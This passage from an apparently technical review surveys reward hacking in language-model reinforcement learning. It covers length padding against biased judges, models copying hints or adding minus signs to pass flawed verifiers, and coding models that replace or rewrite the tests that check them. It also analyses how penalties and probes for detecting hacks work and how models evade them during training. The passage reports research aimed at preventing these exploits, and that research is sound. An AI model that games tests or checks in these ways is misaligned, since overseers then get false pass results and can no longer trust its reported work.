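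Padding reduces a model's accuracy much less than brevity does. A model that shortens its responses beyond a certain point has to leave out reasoning it needs, and its accuracy on hard problems falls. But it can lengthen a response by solving the problem as usual and then adding blank lines, so accuracy may not change until responses run into the token limit, as happened under the steadily growing length bonus in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*.

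Giving the length bonus only to correct answers would not prevent padding, because a correct answer followed by filler still passes the verifier and earns the bonus. A more promising remedy is to stop increasing the bonus beyond a set length, as the later reward in the same paper did.

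## Length control when a judge or a metric scores the answer

When a program checks the answer exactly, blank lines and repeated phrases can't make a wrong answer pass, but learned judges often give longer answers higher scores even when the extra words add no information. Metrics that count matches with a reference can have the same bias, because a longer answer has more chances to match. A reward based on a score with this bias favors longer answers even if it has no explicit length term.

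Suppose a judge passes 50% of concise answers and 60% of padded versions with the same content. If a pass earns a reward of 1, padding adds 0.1 per answer on average, the same as an explicit bonus of 0.1. Deducting 0.1 for padding would cancel this gain. A shaping term can therefore remove an incentive to hack the reward, and dropping the term can increase hacking. DeepSeek avoided the problem by keeping learned judges out of its reasoning tasks, but no exact check exists for an essay or a set of instructions.

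### Separating length from quality

Excess length was an early problem in chat models trained on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. If longer responses tend to win, the reward model learns to give them higher scores, and reinforcement learning then trains the chat model to write longer ones.

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the reward model two output layers, called heads, on a shared network. Training makes the sum of their scores predict which response people preferred. It also makes one head's score follow length as closely as possible and pushes the other's correlation with length towards zero. Reinforcement learning then uses only the second head, which is supposed to measure quality. However, the method doesn't identify why people preferred the longer responses. If some were longer because they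 were more complete, the length head may absorb part of that difference too.

The method also requires training a reward model. Many developers now prompt a general language model to act as the judge, which has no separate length head to discard. Later work has therefore often corrected for length outside the judge. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) statistically adjusts a benchmark's scores for response length. Other work adds a length term to the training reward.

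### Longer instructions and a higher score

*How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write step-by-step instructions, such as how to make glazed nuts in a slow cooker. The prompt gives a goal, a list of resources and the number of steps, and asks for one concise sentence per step. A judge model with 8 billion parameters compares the result with instructions taken from a web page, and passes it only if it finds no critical failures, meaning errors or gaps that would stop a reader from reaching the goal. The judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 80.5% of 200 examples.

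The GRPO reward was a sum of three parts. Instructions earned 1 for passing the judge, 1 for a correctly numbered list with the right number of steps, and up to 1 for length. If $r$ is the length of the instructions divided by the length of the reference, the length reward is

$$R_{\text{len}}(r) = \begin{cases} 1 & |r-1| \le 0.2 \\ \exp\left(-5\,\dfrac{|r-1|-0.2}{0.8}\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

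Instructions within 20% of the reference length get the full point. Those 53% longer than the reference get 0.13 and those half as long get 0.15, so the term penalizes instructions that are too short as well as too long.

The table gives the percentage of test instructions that passed, with the average length relative to the reference in brackets.

| Model | Before training | With length reward | Without length reward |
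|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.29 | 43.52 (1.01) | 54.41 (1.34) |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.52 | 48.62 (1.00) | 67.00 (1.53) |

Without the length reward, Qwen3-8B scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 (64.26) and almost as high as GPT-5 (67.99), though both are far more capable models. Chang and colleagues call the runs without the length reward preliminary, so other settings may also have differed.

The reward is additive, so instructions with a critical failure can still earn two of the three points. The reward did not cause the kind of collapse that Li and colleagues saw with a brevity reward, probably because the model could write sound instructions at the target length.

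### Whether the extra length was useful

In the appendix, Chang and colleagues call the higher scores "verbosity hacking", but in the main text they describe the gains more cautiously as "consistent with length gaming". Two findings give them good reason to suspect this. In early experiments, rewriting instructions to be wordier, while trying not to add information, could raise the scores. They also fitted a regression to the outputs of seven models that had not gone through this training. Among instructions on the same topic, with the same numbers of steps and resources, each extra percentage point of length relative to the reference was associated with about 1.5% higher odds of passing.

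By a rough calculation from that figure, the models trained without the length reward gained about as much as their extra length would predict. Going from 1.00 to 1.53 times the reference length would multiply the odds of passing by about 2.2 and raise a score of 48.62 to about 68; the actual score was 67.00. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the same calculation gives about 56, and the actual score was 54.41.

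Despite this match, the extra words may still have been useful, because answers can also get longer as they improve. Severe vagueness counts as a critical failure, and a recipe for glazed nuts failed because it left out cooking times and did not say whether the lid should be on. Adding those details would make the recipe longer and better. The reference length only reflects how much the writer of one web page chose to include, so it doesn't measure the ideal length.

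Three tests would help to settle the question:

- Pad the shorter model's instructions to 1.53 times the reference length without adding information. If the judge's score rises to about 67, its bias is enough to explain the gain.
- Condense the longer model's instructions to the reference length, keeping every action, quantity and condition. If human readers find no more failures than before, the extra words were padding. If they find more, some necessary detail needed the space.
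- Ask human annotators to look for critical failures in both models' instructions, without telling them which model wrote which.

Chang and colleagues report none of these tests, but they did have GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rescore the models trained with the length reward, and the gains held up. For Qwen3-8B, GPT-5's score rose from 32.63 to 41.39 and Gemini's from 20.10 to 28.13. This is useful evidence for the 10-point gain with length control, but neither model rescored the longer instructions. GPT-5 would also be a weak check on those, because Chang and colleagues trained their judge on GPT-5's verdicts and the two may share the same bias.

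The longer instructions probably did not follow the request for concise steps, even if some of the extra detail was useful. Designers who care about that request have a reason to keep the length reward whatever the test results are.

### More emotion words, more chances to match

A metric's loophole can sometimes be found in its definition, whereas the judge's bias in *How2Everything* has to be inferred from experiments. *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to list the emotions of a person in a short video, with no fixed vocabulary. The metric compares the list with human labels and groups words of similar meaning, so that "joyful" can match "happy". Adding a synonym doesn't lower the score, and adding a different word may raise it by matching a label that the list had missed.

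Lian and colleagues used this metric as the reward, and the model began to produce long lists of redundant emotion words. They describe this as reward hacking because it made the output slower to produce and harder to read. They then multiplied the reward by one of three penalties. Each leaves the reward unchanged if the list has no more words than the human labels. If the labels contain $m$ words and the model lists a larger number $n$, the penalties are

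$$P_1 = \frac{1}{n-m+1}, \qquad P_2 = \frac{m}{n}, \qquad P_3 = \frac{\log m}{\log n}$$

| Penalty | Share of reward kept for 6 words when the labels have 3 | Score on the metric |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 68.39 |
| $P_3$ | 0.61 | 68.05 |
| $P_2$ | 0.50 | 67.79 |
| $P_1$ | 0.25 | 67.60 |

All three penalties stopped the overlong lists. Lian and colleagues report that the reward also degraded with the strictest, $P_1$, so they prefer the other two. The third is not the mildest when the labels contain a single word, because $\log m$ is then zero and any longer list loses its whole reward. In three repeat runs with each penalty, the average scores were between 67.74 and 68.05, so the choice of formula made little difference to the metric.

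The exploit raised scores far less than in *How2Everything*. A version trained on the same data without reinforcement learning scored 62.84, so reinforcement learning added about 5.6 points without a penalty and 5.2 with $P_3$. Most of the gain did not depend on the longer lists. The small loss from the penalty isn't evidence of worse answers, because it was measured with the same metric that gave higher scores for extra words.

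The penalty did not stop the model from being too specific on other tasks. Lian and colleagues found that it often listed finer emotions on four sentiment benchmarks, where "positive" or "negative" would have been enough. The version with $P_3$ scored slightly lower than the earlier AffectGPT model on all four, such as 79.39 against 81.30 on one.

### Long answers under a scoring rubric

A scoring rubric can create a similar incentive. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions. Each question has a list of weighted criteria, and a language model judges whether the response meets each one. The paper is mainly about whether inexpensive judges can train a model as well as expensive ones, but an appendix covers changes in response length.

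In the legal and financial runs, average responses grew from about 1,900 and 2,400 tokens to about 4,900, just under the 5,000-token limit. By the end of training, between 35% and 96% of responses reached the limit, depending on the run. Responses grew with every judge the researchers used in these two fields.

Plesner and colleagues describe no length control other than the token limit, and their reward had no length penalty. Their settings list a penalty for drifting from the starting model, but the training objective did not include it.

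A limit of this kind has less effect here than in mathematics, where a truncated response usually scores zero. Under a rubric, a response that stops in mid-sentence can keep its credit for every criterion it has already met. The model can therefore cover more and more points, some of which may match the rubric, and lose little when it reaches the limit. Criteria with negative weights can offset this, but only for the faults that the rubric's writers listed.

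Plesner and colleagues did not test for reward hacking, and they say their observations can't distinguish useful elaboration from exploitation. Some of the added length is probably useful, since a legal answer that covers more of the relevant issues is often better. The test scores can't be used to tell how much, because language models assign them with the same rubrics used in training and may share the training judges' bias towards length. The financial run with 96% of responses cut off scored 0.38, against 0.45 or 0.46 for runs with four other judges. This suggests that writing up to the limit can lower scores, although other flaws in that run's judge may have contributed.

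The same paper reports one collapse in the opposite direction. A 1.7-billion-parameter model's responses shrank from 808 tokens to about one when it was trained on medical questions with a judge whose verdicts were close to random.

### A model that wrote too little

Responses can get shorter during training even when the judge is biased towards length. In *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, Gulhane and Indurthi (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about images. A rule checked answers where an exact check was possible, and a learned reward model scored answers to open-ended questions. They note that the reward model tended to score wordy explanations above correct ones, yet responses got steadily shorter.

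The paper calls this reward hacking through brevity and says that the short responses were often incomplete or wrong. The training curves make this less clear, because the accuracy reward rose while the responses shrank. About three quarters of the training questions had answers that a rule could check, so the brevity may have come mainly from those questions rather than from the learned judge. A shorter response to a question with a numerical answer is not an exploit if it is still correct.

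One length penalty applies to a wrong response only if it is shorter than the shortest correct response to the same question. If the correct responses have 120 and 200 tokens, a wrong response of 50 tokens gets a deduction for the missing 70, up to a maximum, and a wrong response of 130 tokens gets none. Correct responses never receive the deduction, so the model has no direct incentive to pad them, but it could avoid the deduction by padding its wrong ones.

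With this penalty, response length stopped falling. The table gives average scores from three training runs.

| Benchmark | Without length penalty | With length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MathVerse | 41.88 | 44.52 |
| MATH-Vision | 25.92 | 24.08 |
| MathVista | 67.40 | 68.00 |
| MMMU | 48.00 | 47.11 |
| MMMU-Pro | 32.08 | 31.56 |

With the penalty, scores rose on MathVerse and MathVista, which Gulhane and Indurthi emphasise, but fell on the other three benchmarks. The average over all five was 43.1 with and without the penalty. If short responses had been causing many wrong answers, restoring the length should have raised the average. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the penalty controls length than that the short responses were a harmful exploit.

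### Repetition that a length penalty misses

A length penalty works best when each extra token adds about the same small amount to the reward. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that it works badly with a reward model that scores each step of a solution, where a few tokens can add a lot.

In one experiment, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct was trained on competition mathematics with a reward for the correct final answer plus the sum of the scores for each step of its solution. Because the step scores were positive, every extra step increased the total. The model learned to add short, empty steps, some of them only a word or an emoji. In one solution, the useful steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98 each, and later steps such as "ready" and "nothing" still scored 0.12 or 0.13. The whole response scored 146.42. The model was less accurate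 than when it was trained with the reward for correct answers alone.

To see whether a length penalty would help, Gao and colleagues padded correct solutions by adding nonsense steps at the end, repeating a step from the middle, or repeating the last sentence. Under the penalised reward, solutions with either of the first two kinds of filler scored well above the originals, as did solutions with enough copies of the last sentence. The penalised reward therefore still favoured repetition, though this test used artificial solutions and was not a training run with a length penalty.

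An invented example suggests why a stronger penalty is not an easy fix. Suppose a nonsense step has 3 tokens and scores 0.12, while a useful step has 30 tokens and scores 0.95. To give the nonsense step a negative net score, the penalty must exceed 0.04 per token. Because real reasoning takes more words, that penalty would subtract more than 1.2 from the useful step and make its net score negative too.

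### Correcting the reward itself

Gao and colleagues changed the step scores instead, in two ways. Their Clip method subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero. Good steps then score zero and poor steps score below zero, so extra steps can't raise the total. The method may slightly favour solutions with fewer steps, which have fewer chances of a deduction. Their Delta method rewards the differences between the scores of neighbouring steps. Most of the scores cancel when these differences are added up, much as in potential-based shaping, so the total stays bounded however many steps the model writes. They report that both methods consistently stabilised training on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

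Preference As Reward (PAR) applies a similar limit to a reward model that scores whole responses. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), who introduced it in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace the raw score $r$ with

$$\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference response to the same prompt and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The result estimates the probability that a person would prefer the new response to the reference. A response that scores 2 points above the reference gets 0.88, and one that scores 6 points above gets 0.998. Once a response is clearly better than the reference, pushing the raw score higher gains almost nothing. This is useful because very high scores are often a sign that the model has found a fault in the reward model.

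Fu and colleagues tested PAR on Gemma2-2B, a small open model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses, PAR's win rate was at least 5 percentage points higher than that of any other reward-shaping method they tried. PAR also resisted reward hacking through two full passes over the training data.

PAR does not remove a bias towards length. The logistic function keeps responses in the same order, so if the reward model scores a padded response above a concise one, PAR does too. PAR only shrinks the difference when both scores are high, and GRPO can undo this. If half the responses in a group are 4 points above the reference and the other half are 6 above, PAR shrinks the gap between them from 2 to about 0.016. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, so the advantages are −1 and +1 with or without PAR. PAR should therefore help more with training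 methods that do not rescale rewards within each group.

Dynalize, a method from October 2026, instead adds penalties as exploits are found. Lian and colleagues did much the same by hand when they noticed the long lists of emotion words and wrote a penalty for them. Waiting for an exploit avoids penalising behaviour that may never become a problem, but it depends on recognising the exploit. That is harder with a 4,900-token legal answer than with a long list of synonyms, because someone has to read the answer and decide whether the added material is worth having.

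## Exploits of the correctness check itself

Open-Reasoner-Zero claims that a minimal reward leaves no room for hacking, but this assumes that only correct answers earn the reward. Skalse and colleagues' theorem gives a general reason to doubt the claim, and several experiments have since tested it by training models on plain 0/1 rewards that also give a 1 to some wrong answers.

### How an accepted error becomes the target

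*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies a verifier that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the usual name for training against an automatic check.) The paper defines a hack as a wrong response that passes. If $p$ is the share of responses that pass and $q$ is the share of passing responses that are hacks, then the average reward is $p$, but the share of correct responses is $p(1-q)$. If $p$ rises from 50% to 80% while $q$ rises from 20% to 60%, the average reward goes up but the share of correct responses falls from 40% to 32%.

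GRPO gives the same advantage to correct responses and to hacks that pass the check. In a group with two correct responses, two such hacks and four rejected responses, the four that pass each get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. Whether correct responses or hacks become more common depends on how the update changes the model, and a hack is often easier to produce than a solution.

Moya and colleagues studied exploits of the correctness check with a digit-replacement task. Each prompt gives a rule for replacing each 1 or 2 with a pair of digits, followed by six digits to convert, so the correct answer has twelve digits. The verifier checks only the last two. Each prompt also includes a hint with the correct last two digits but at least one error in the first ten, so a model can pass by copying the hint instead of doing the conversion.

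The starting checkpoints came from supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, first on correct solutions and then also on examples that copied the hint. For one checkpoint, the final 80 updates used 30% correct solutions, 30% copied hints and 40% answers with a wrong last digit, which the verifier rejects. A second checkpoint used a 40/40/20 mixture of the same three types. GRPO then ran for 20 rounds of 16 responses each, with no format bonus, length term or penalty for drifting from the starting model, though a malformed answer scored zero.

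| Final fine-tuning mixture (correct / copied hint / rejected) | Accepted by the verifier | Correct | Hacks among accepted responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 / 30 / 40 | 69.5% → 99.4% | 30.5% → 2.2% | 56.2% → 97.8% |
| 40 / 40 / 20 | 80.5% → 98.8% | 31.2% → 0.5% | 61.2% → 99.5% |

With the first mixture, the runs for all five random seeds changed in the same direction. This clearly shows that a reward without shaping terms can still be exploited. But Moya and colleagues had taught the model the hack and put the material for it in every prompt. The experiment therefore shows how quickly training can amplify an existing habit, but provides little evidence of how often a model would discover one.

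### When hacking grows

Moya and colleagues also derive a condition for when the hacked share $q$ grows. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which a small change to the model's parameters most quickly raises the log-probability of correct responses, hacks and rejected responses. If training takes exact, infinitesimally small steps, $q$ grows exactly when

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

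The first term, leakage, is positive when a change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct responses. It is negative when learning to solve the task draws the model away from hacks. The second term, hack bias, is never negative. It grows with $q$ because hacks supply more of the reward signal when they make up more of the passing responses.

Suppose leakage is −0.2 and the squared distance in the second term is 1. At a hacked share of 10%, the sum is −0.1 and the share shrinks. At 30%, the sum is +0.1 and the share grows, which strengthens hack bias further if the directions stay the same. The directions usually change during training, so the condition describes the current step and doesn't predict the final result.

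Simulations with simple choice problems fit this account. When hacks made up 10% of passing responses at the start, acceptance and correctness both rose throughout the run. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

The average share of hacks does not show how the verifier's errors are spread across problems. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplications. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct product and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the number of accepted errors fixed. Before reinforcement learning, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. Afterwards, that share fell to 2.5% when every problem had its own wrong answer, but rose to 16.0% when all 64 shared one. True accuracy was 97.4% in the first case and 84.0% in the second.

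All problems train the same parameters, so if the correctness check mistakenly accepts "48" on one problem, "48" becomes more likely on other problems too, while rejecting it makes it less likely. When each problem had its own parameters, these effects across problems disappeared.

The 16.0% average isn't good evidence that training amplified the shared error, because the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56% and their median was below the starting level. But at the next higher learning rate, the hacked share rose in all ten runs. Which errors a fix to the verifier removes also matters, since two fixes that removed the same number of errors led to final accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart.

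Experiments with larger models also show that a verifier's error rate is a poor predictor of how much its errors harm training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors to an exact verifier for sums of decimal numbers, then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final result. A rule that rejected correct answers in a common format had the same effect, because the models stopped using that format. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

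Consistently accepting wrong answers did more harm. When the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right one, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. Almost all rewards in a group were then equal, so the models stopped improving. Accepting any response that contained the word "Certainly" had a similar effect. When the accepted word was "python" instead, accuracy fell to nearly zero, because the models learned to write code-like text and make up its output.

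Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how common the rewarded behaviour is at the start of training and whether it tends to accompany correct answers. A model can open politely and still do the arithmetic well, but inventing program output replaces the arithmetic. They also changed the verifier to accept near misses on only one side of the right answer, which halved the range it accepted. The new verifier made fewer mistakes before training, but the models trained with it did worse.

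### A grader that accepts negative numbers

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) used a flawed verifier that gave 1 to the correct answer or any negative number, and 0 to everything else. *Multi-Reward Hacking* imitated this flaw with a separate reward for negative answers. Wang, Joshi and colleagues trained on about 24,000 mathematics problems with RLOO, which, like GRPO, compares responses to the same prompt.

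The models learned to exploit a flaw in the correctness check. In one example, a model worked through a problem about arranging books, reached 115,200, and put a minus sign in front of its answer. The reward had no term for sign, format or length, so the incentive to add the minus sign came entirely from the correctness check.

A minus sign works on every problem, so *Wrong the Same Way* would predict that training favours this kind of shared error. But a Qwen2.5-3B model still learned to exploit the flaw when Wang and colleagues applied it to only half of the data and reworded the instructions for that half.

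Models can also exploit a perfect check of the final answer when they can get that answer without being able to solve the problem. In another experiment, the same researchers put the correct answer in the prompt, disguised as a problem number, and models learned to copy it. They then tried hints that required up to three steps of calculation. Models took longer to exploit these, but the reward still ended near its maximum in every version. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham et al., 2026) describes a similar problem with multiple-choice logic questions, where a guess can earn full reward without sound reasoning.

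*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* trained each model until it earned more reward than an honest counterpart, because testing the detector required models that hack. The results therefore can't show how often ordinary training would find such flaws.

### Coding tests as the target

In programming, the verifier usually runs the model's code against tests. An informal study trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard LeetCode problems in a setting where submitted code could replace the function that ran the tests. The prompt included the function's name but not the fact that it could be replaced. The model received a reward for passing the tests and a small format reward for putting its code in a proper Python block.

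Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit the tests in 0.09% of its responses. During GRPO training, it found the loophole after about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, 79% of its responses on the evaluation problems passed only because they replaced the test function. Another 14% solved the problem but also replaced the function. A model trained with the loophole closed hacked about 0% of the time.

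The study had no run without the format reward, but that reward is an unlikely cause of the hacking because honest and hacking responses could both earn it by using the right block. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) used a similar reward, with 0.5 for code that compiles and 3 for passing every test. A correct solution and a successful hack each earn 3.5, while an honest failure that compiles earns 0.5. Without the compiling bonus, the rewards would be 3, 3 and 0, so a successful hack would still earn 3 more than an honest failure, and GRPO's advantages would be unchanged.

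Wu and Tang let two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, rewrite the tests used to check their solutions. Both models tried this from the start, but their solutions often failed the rewritten tests. After about ten steps, they switched to solving the problems without rewriting the tests. They had little success on medium and hard problems, and after about step 25 they returned to rewriting the tests, this time successfully. The same sequence appeared with five random seeds for each model.

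When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini-instruct kept solving them honestly, but Llama still returned to hacking. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to hacking. Since the tests were equally easy to rewrite at every limit, this is good evidence that a shortage of reward from honest solutions encourages hacking.

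Models don't always learn to exploit a flawed correctness check, however. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the research organisation EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable verifier and hints that made the exploits possible to work out. EleutherAI trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and tried many variations of the training method. The models learned to hack only very slowly, or not at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. Some of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that the incomplete tests missed.

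The tendency to use exploits may depend on the type of model. EleutherAI also fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on 13 others. When told to look for exploits, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35%. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5%.

A difference in models can't be the whole explanation, because the informal study saw frequent hacking in Qwen3-4B. Another possible explanation is that the study's single loophole worked on every problem, whereas EleutherAI's 26 verifiers needed different exploits. That would fit the multiplication results in *Wrong the Same Way*, but nobody has tested it by varying the number of exploits in the same coding task.

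### Penalising detected hacks or discarding them

A detector can run during training and deduct points from any response it flags. This penalty is itself a hand-designed reward term, so a strict minimalist has reason to be wary of it. Trainers can instead discard flagged responses before the update, without changing the reward formula. rStar2-Agent similarly used a filter to deal with messy tool use.

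Suppose a group of 16 contains eight hacks, four correct solutions and four honest failures, and the detector makes no mistakes. If the penalty lowers the reward for hacks to that of an honest failure, the correct solutions get an advantage of +1.73 and the hacks and honest failures get −0.58, so the update pushes the model away from hacking. Discarding the hacks and recomputing the average instead gives the correct solutions +1 and the failures −1, and the hacks have no direct effect on the update.

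In the informal study, both methods worked well with a perfect detector. Hacking stayed near 0% with the penalty and rose to 0.9% with discarding, and both trained models solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole. The study did not count responses as hacks if they solved the problem but also replaced the tests, so discarding left them in, and they became more common.

When detectors were less accurate, penalties prevented hacking more reliably than discarding but harmed learning more, because they also punished honest solutions. Across all accuracy levels, hacking rose above 20% in four runs with discarding and one with penalties. This comparison is weak because each setting had only three seeds.

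*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports less encouraging results on the same coding task, using ten seeds and 400 training steps. It tested two kinds of detector, a probe that reads the model's internal activity and a language model acting as judge. With a simple penalty based on either one, the model still learned to hack in most runs, and the trained models solved fewer problems than a model trained without the loophole. The detectors were accurate before training but became less reliable as the model adapted to them.

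Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking, but they also increased the incentive to satisfy the detector instead of solving the task. With the strongest penalty, 40% of runs ended with almost no correct solutions. Discarding responses flagged by a probe reduced this problem, though some runs still hacked. When judges flagged the responses, discarding worked no better than penalties. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend discarding responses when the detector is a probe, whereas the informal study had favoured penalties for preventing hacks.

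Their figures help to explain when a penalty can work. Passing the tests earned 3 points and compiling earned 0.5. Suppose a flagged response loses 3 points, the detector is right with probability $a$ on any response, and an honest attempt always compiles and succeeds with probability $s$. The expected rewards are

$$\text{hack: } 3.5 - 3a \qquad\qquad \text{honest attempt: } 0.5 + 3s - 3(1-a)$$

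With $a = 0.9$ and $s = 0.35$, these come to 0.80 and 1.25, the values that Wong and colleagues give. In general, honesty yields more reward when $a > 1 - s/2$. At a success rate of 20%, the detector must therefore be right more than 90% of the time, but at 49% it needs only about 76%. The compiling bonus would cancel out of this comparison whatever its size. The calculation assumes that the detector's errors are random. If it consistently misses one kind of hack, the model can shift towards that kind during training, which lowers the detector's accuracy.

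Training on easier problems also reduced hacking when there was no detector. Every run hacked on the hard problems, where the starting success rate was 20%, but only 60% of runs hacked on an easier set, where it was 49%. Hacking still earned a higher reward than an honest attempt on both sets, but GRPO reinforces it less when honest successes are common. In a group of 16 responses, a single hack gets an advantage of 3.87 if the other 15 fail and 0.88 if eight of them are correct.

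Wong and colleagues also tested their changes on a medical chat task, where the reward gave partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess, and a biography-writing task, where the model earned points for adding false details. In the medical task, with a more capable judge, a more sensitive threshold and easier questions, hacking fell to the level of a model trained without the faulty incentive, and performance did not suffer. The improved probe did nearly as well in that task but had little effect in the biography task. They concluded that no method fully removed hacking without some loss of performance.

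A penalty's place in the calculation also matters. Wu and Tang subtract theirs before GRPO normalises the rewards, so the group's average and spread reflect it. Their detector measures how closely the model's internal activity matches a general pattern for taking shortcuts, which they extracted from sentences unrelated to programming. They report that the penalty suppressed hacking more robustly than altering the model's internal activity while it was writing.

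### Why a detector needs outside information

Moya and colleagues prove that hacking cannot be detected from the verifier's own records alone. If the verifier accepts the same answers in two cases, the prompts, responses, rewards and updates follow the same pattern, even if every accepted answer is correct in one case and some are wrong in the other. No program given only these records can tell the cases apart. A useful detector therefore needs other information, such as a judge's knowledge of what cheating looks like or some labelled examples.

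The paper's own remedy audits a sample of accepted responses by checking whether they are truly correct. It then adjusts each update to make the hacks it has found less likely, after removing the part of the adjustment that would change the overall acceptance rate. Because the adjustment leaves that rate alone, making hacks less likely should make correct answers more likely. In the digit task, ordinary GRPO ended with 2.2% correct answers. With this correction, the model reached 97.2% when every accepted response was audited and 95.2% when a quarter were. The labels were exact and the task was tiny, so these figures are probably optimistic for harder problems.

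*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* describes a method that needs less labelling. The method groups responses by how each would change the model in training, and an expert inspects 16 examples from each group. In the experiments, a language model took the expert's place. The researchers used the results to choose which responses to keep for fine-tuning, which reduced hacking and improved performance on the real task. This supports discarding suspected hacks, although fine-tuning on selected responses differs from reinforcement learning with GRPO.

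An exact verifier can also help when it is impractical to use at every step. Egashira and colleagues alternated one with their flawed verifiers. Using it once every ten steps overcame most of the damage in the runs that had stopped improving. In the run that rewarded the word "python", the same schedule only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required using the exact verifier every second step.
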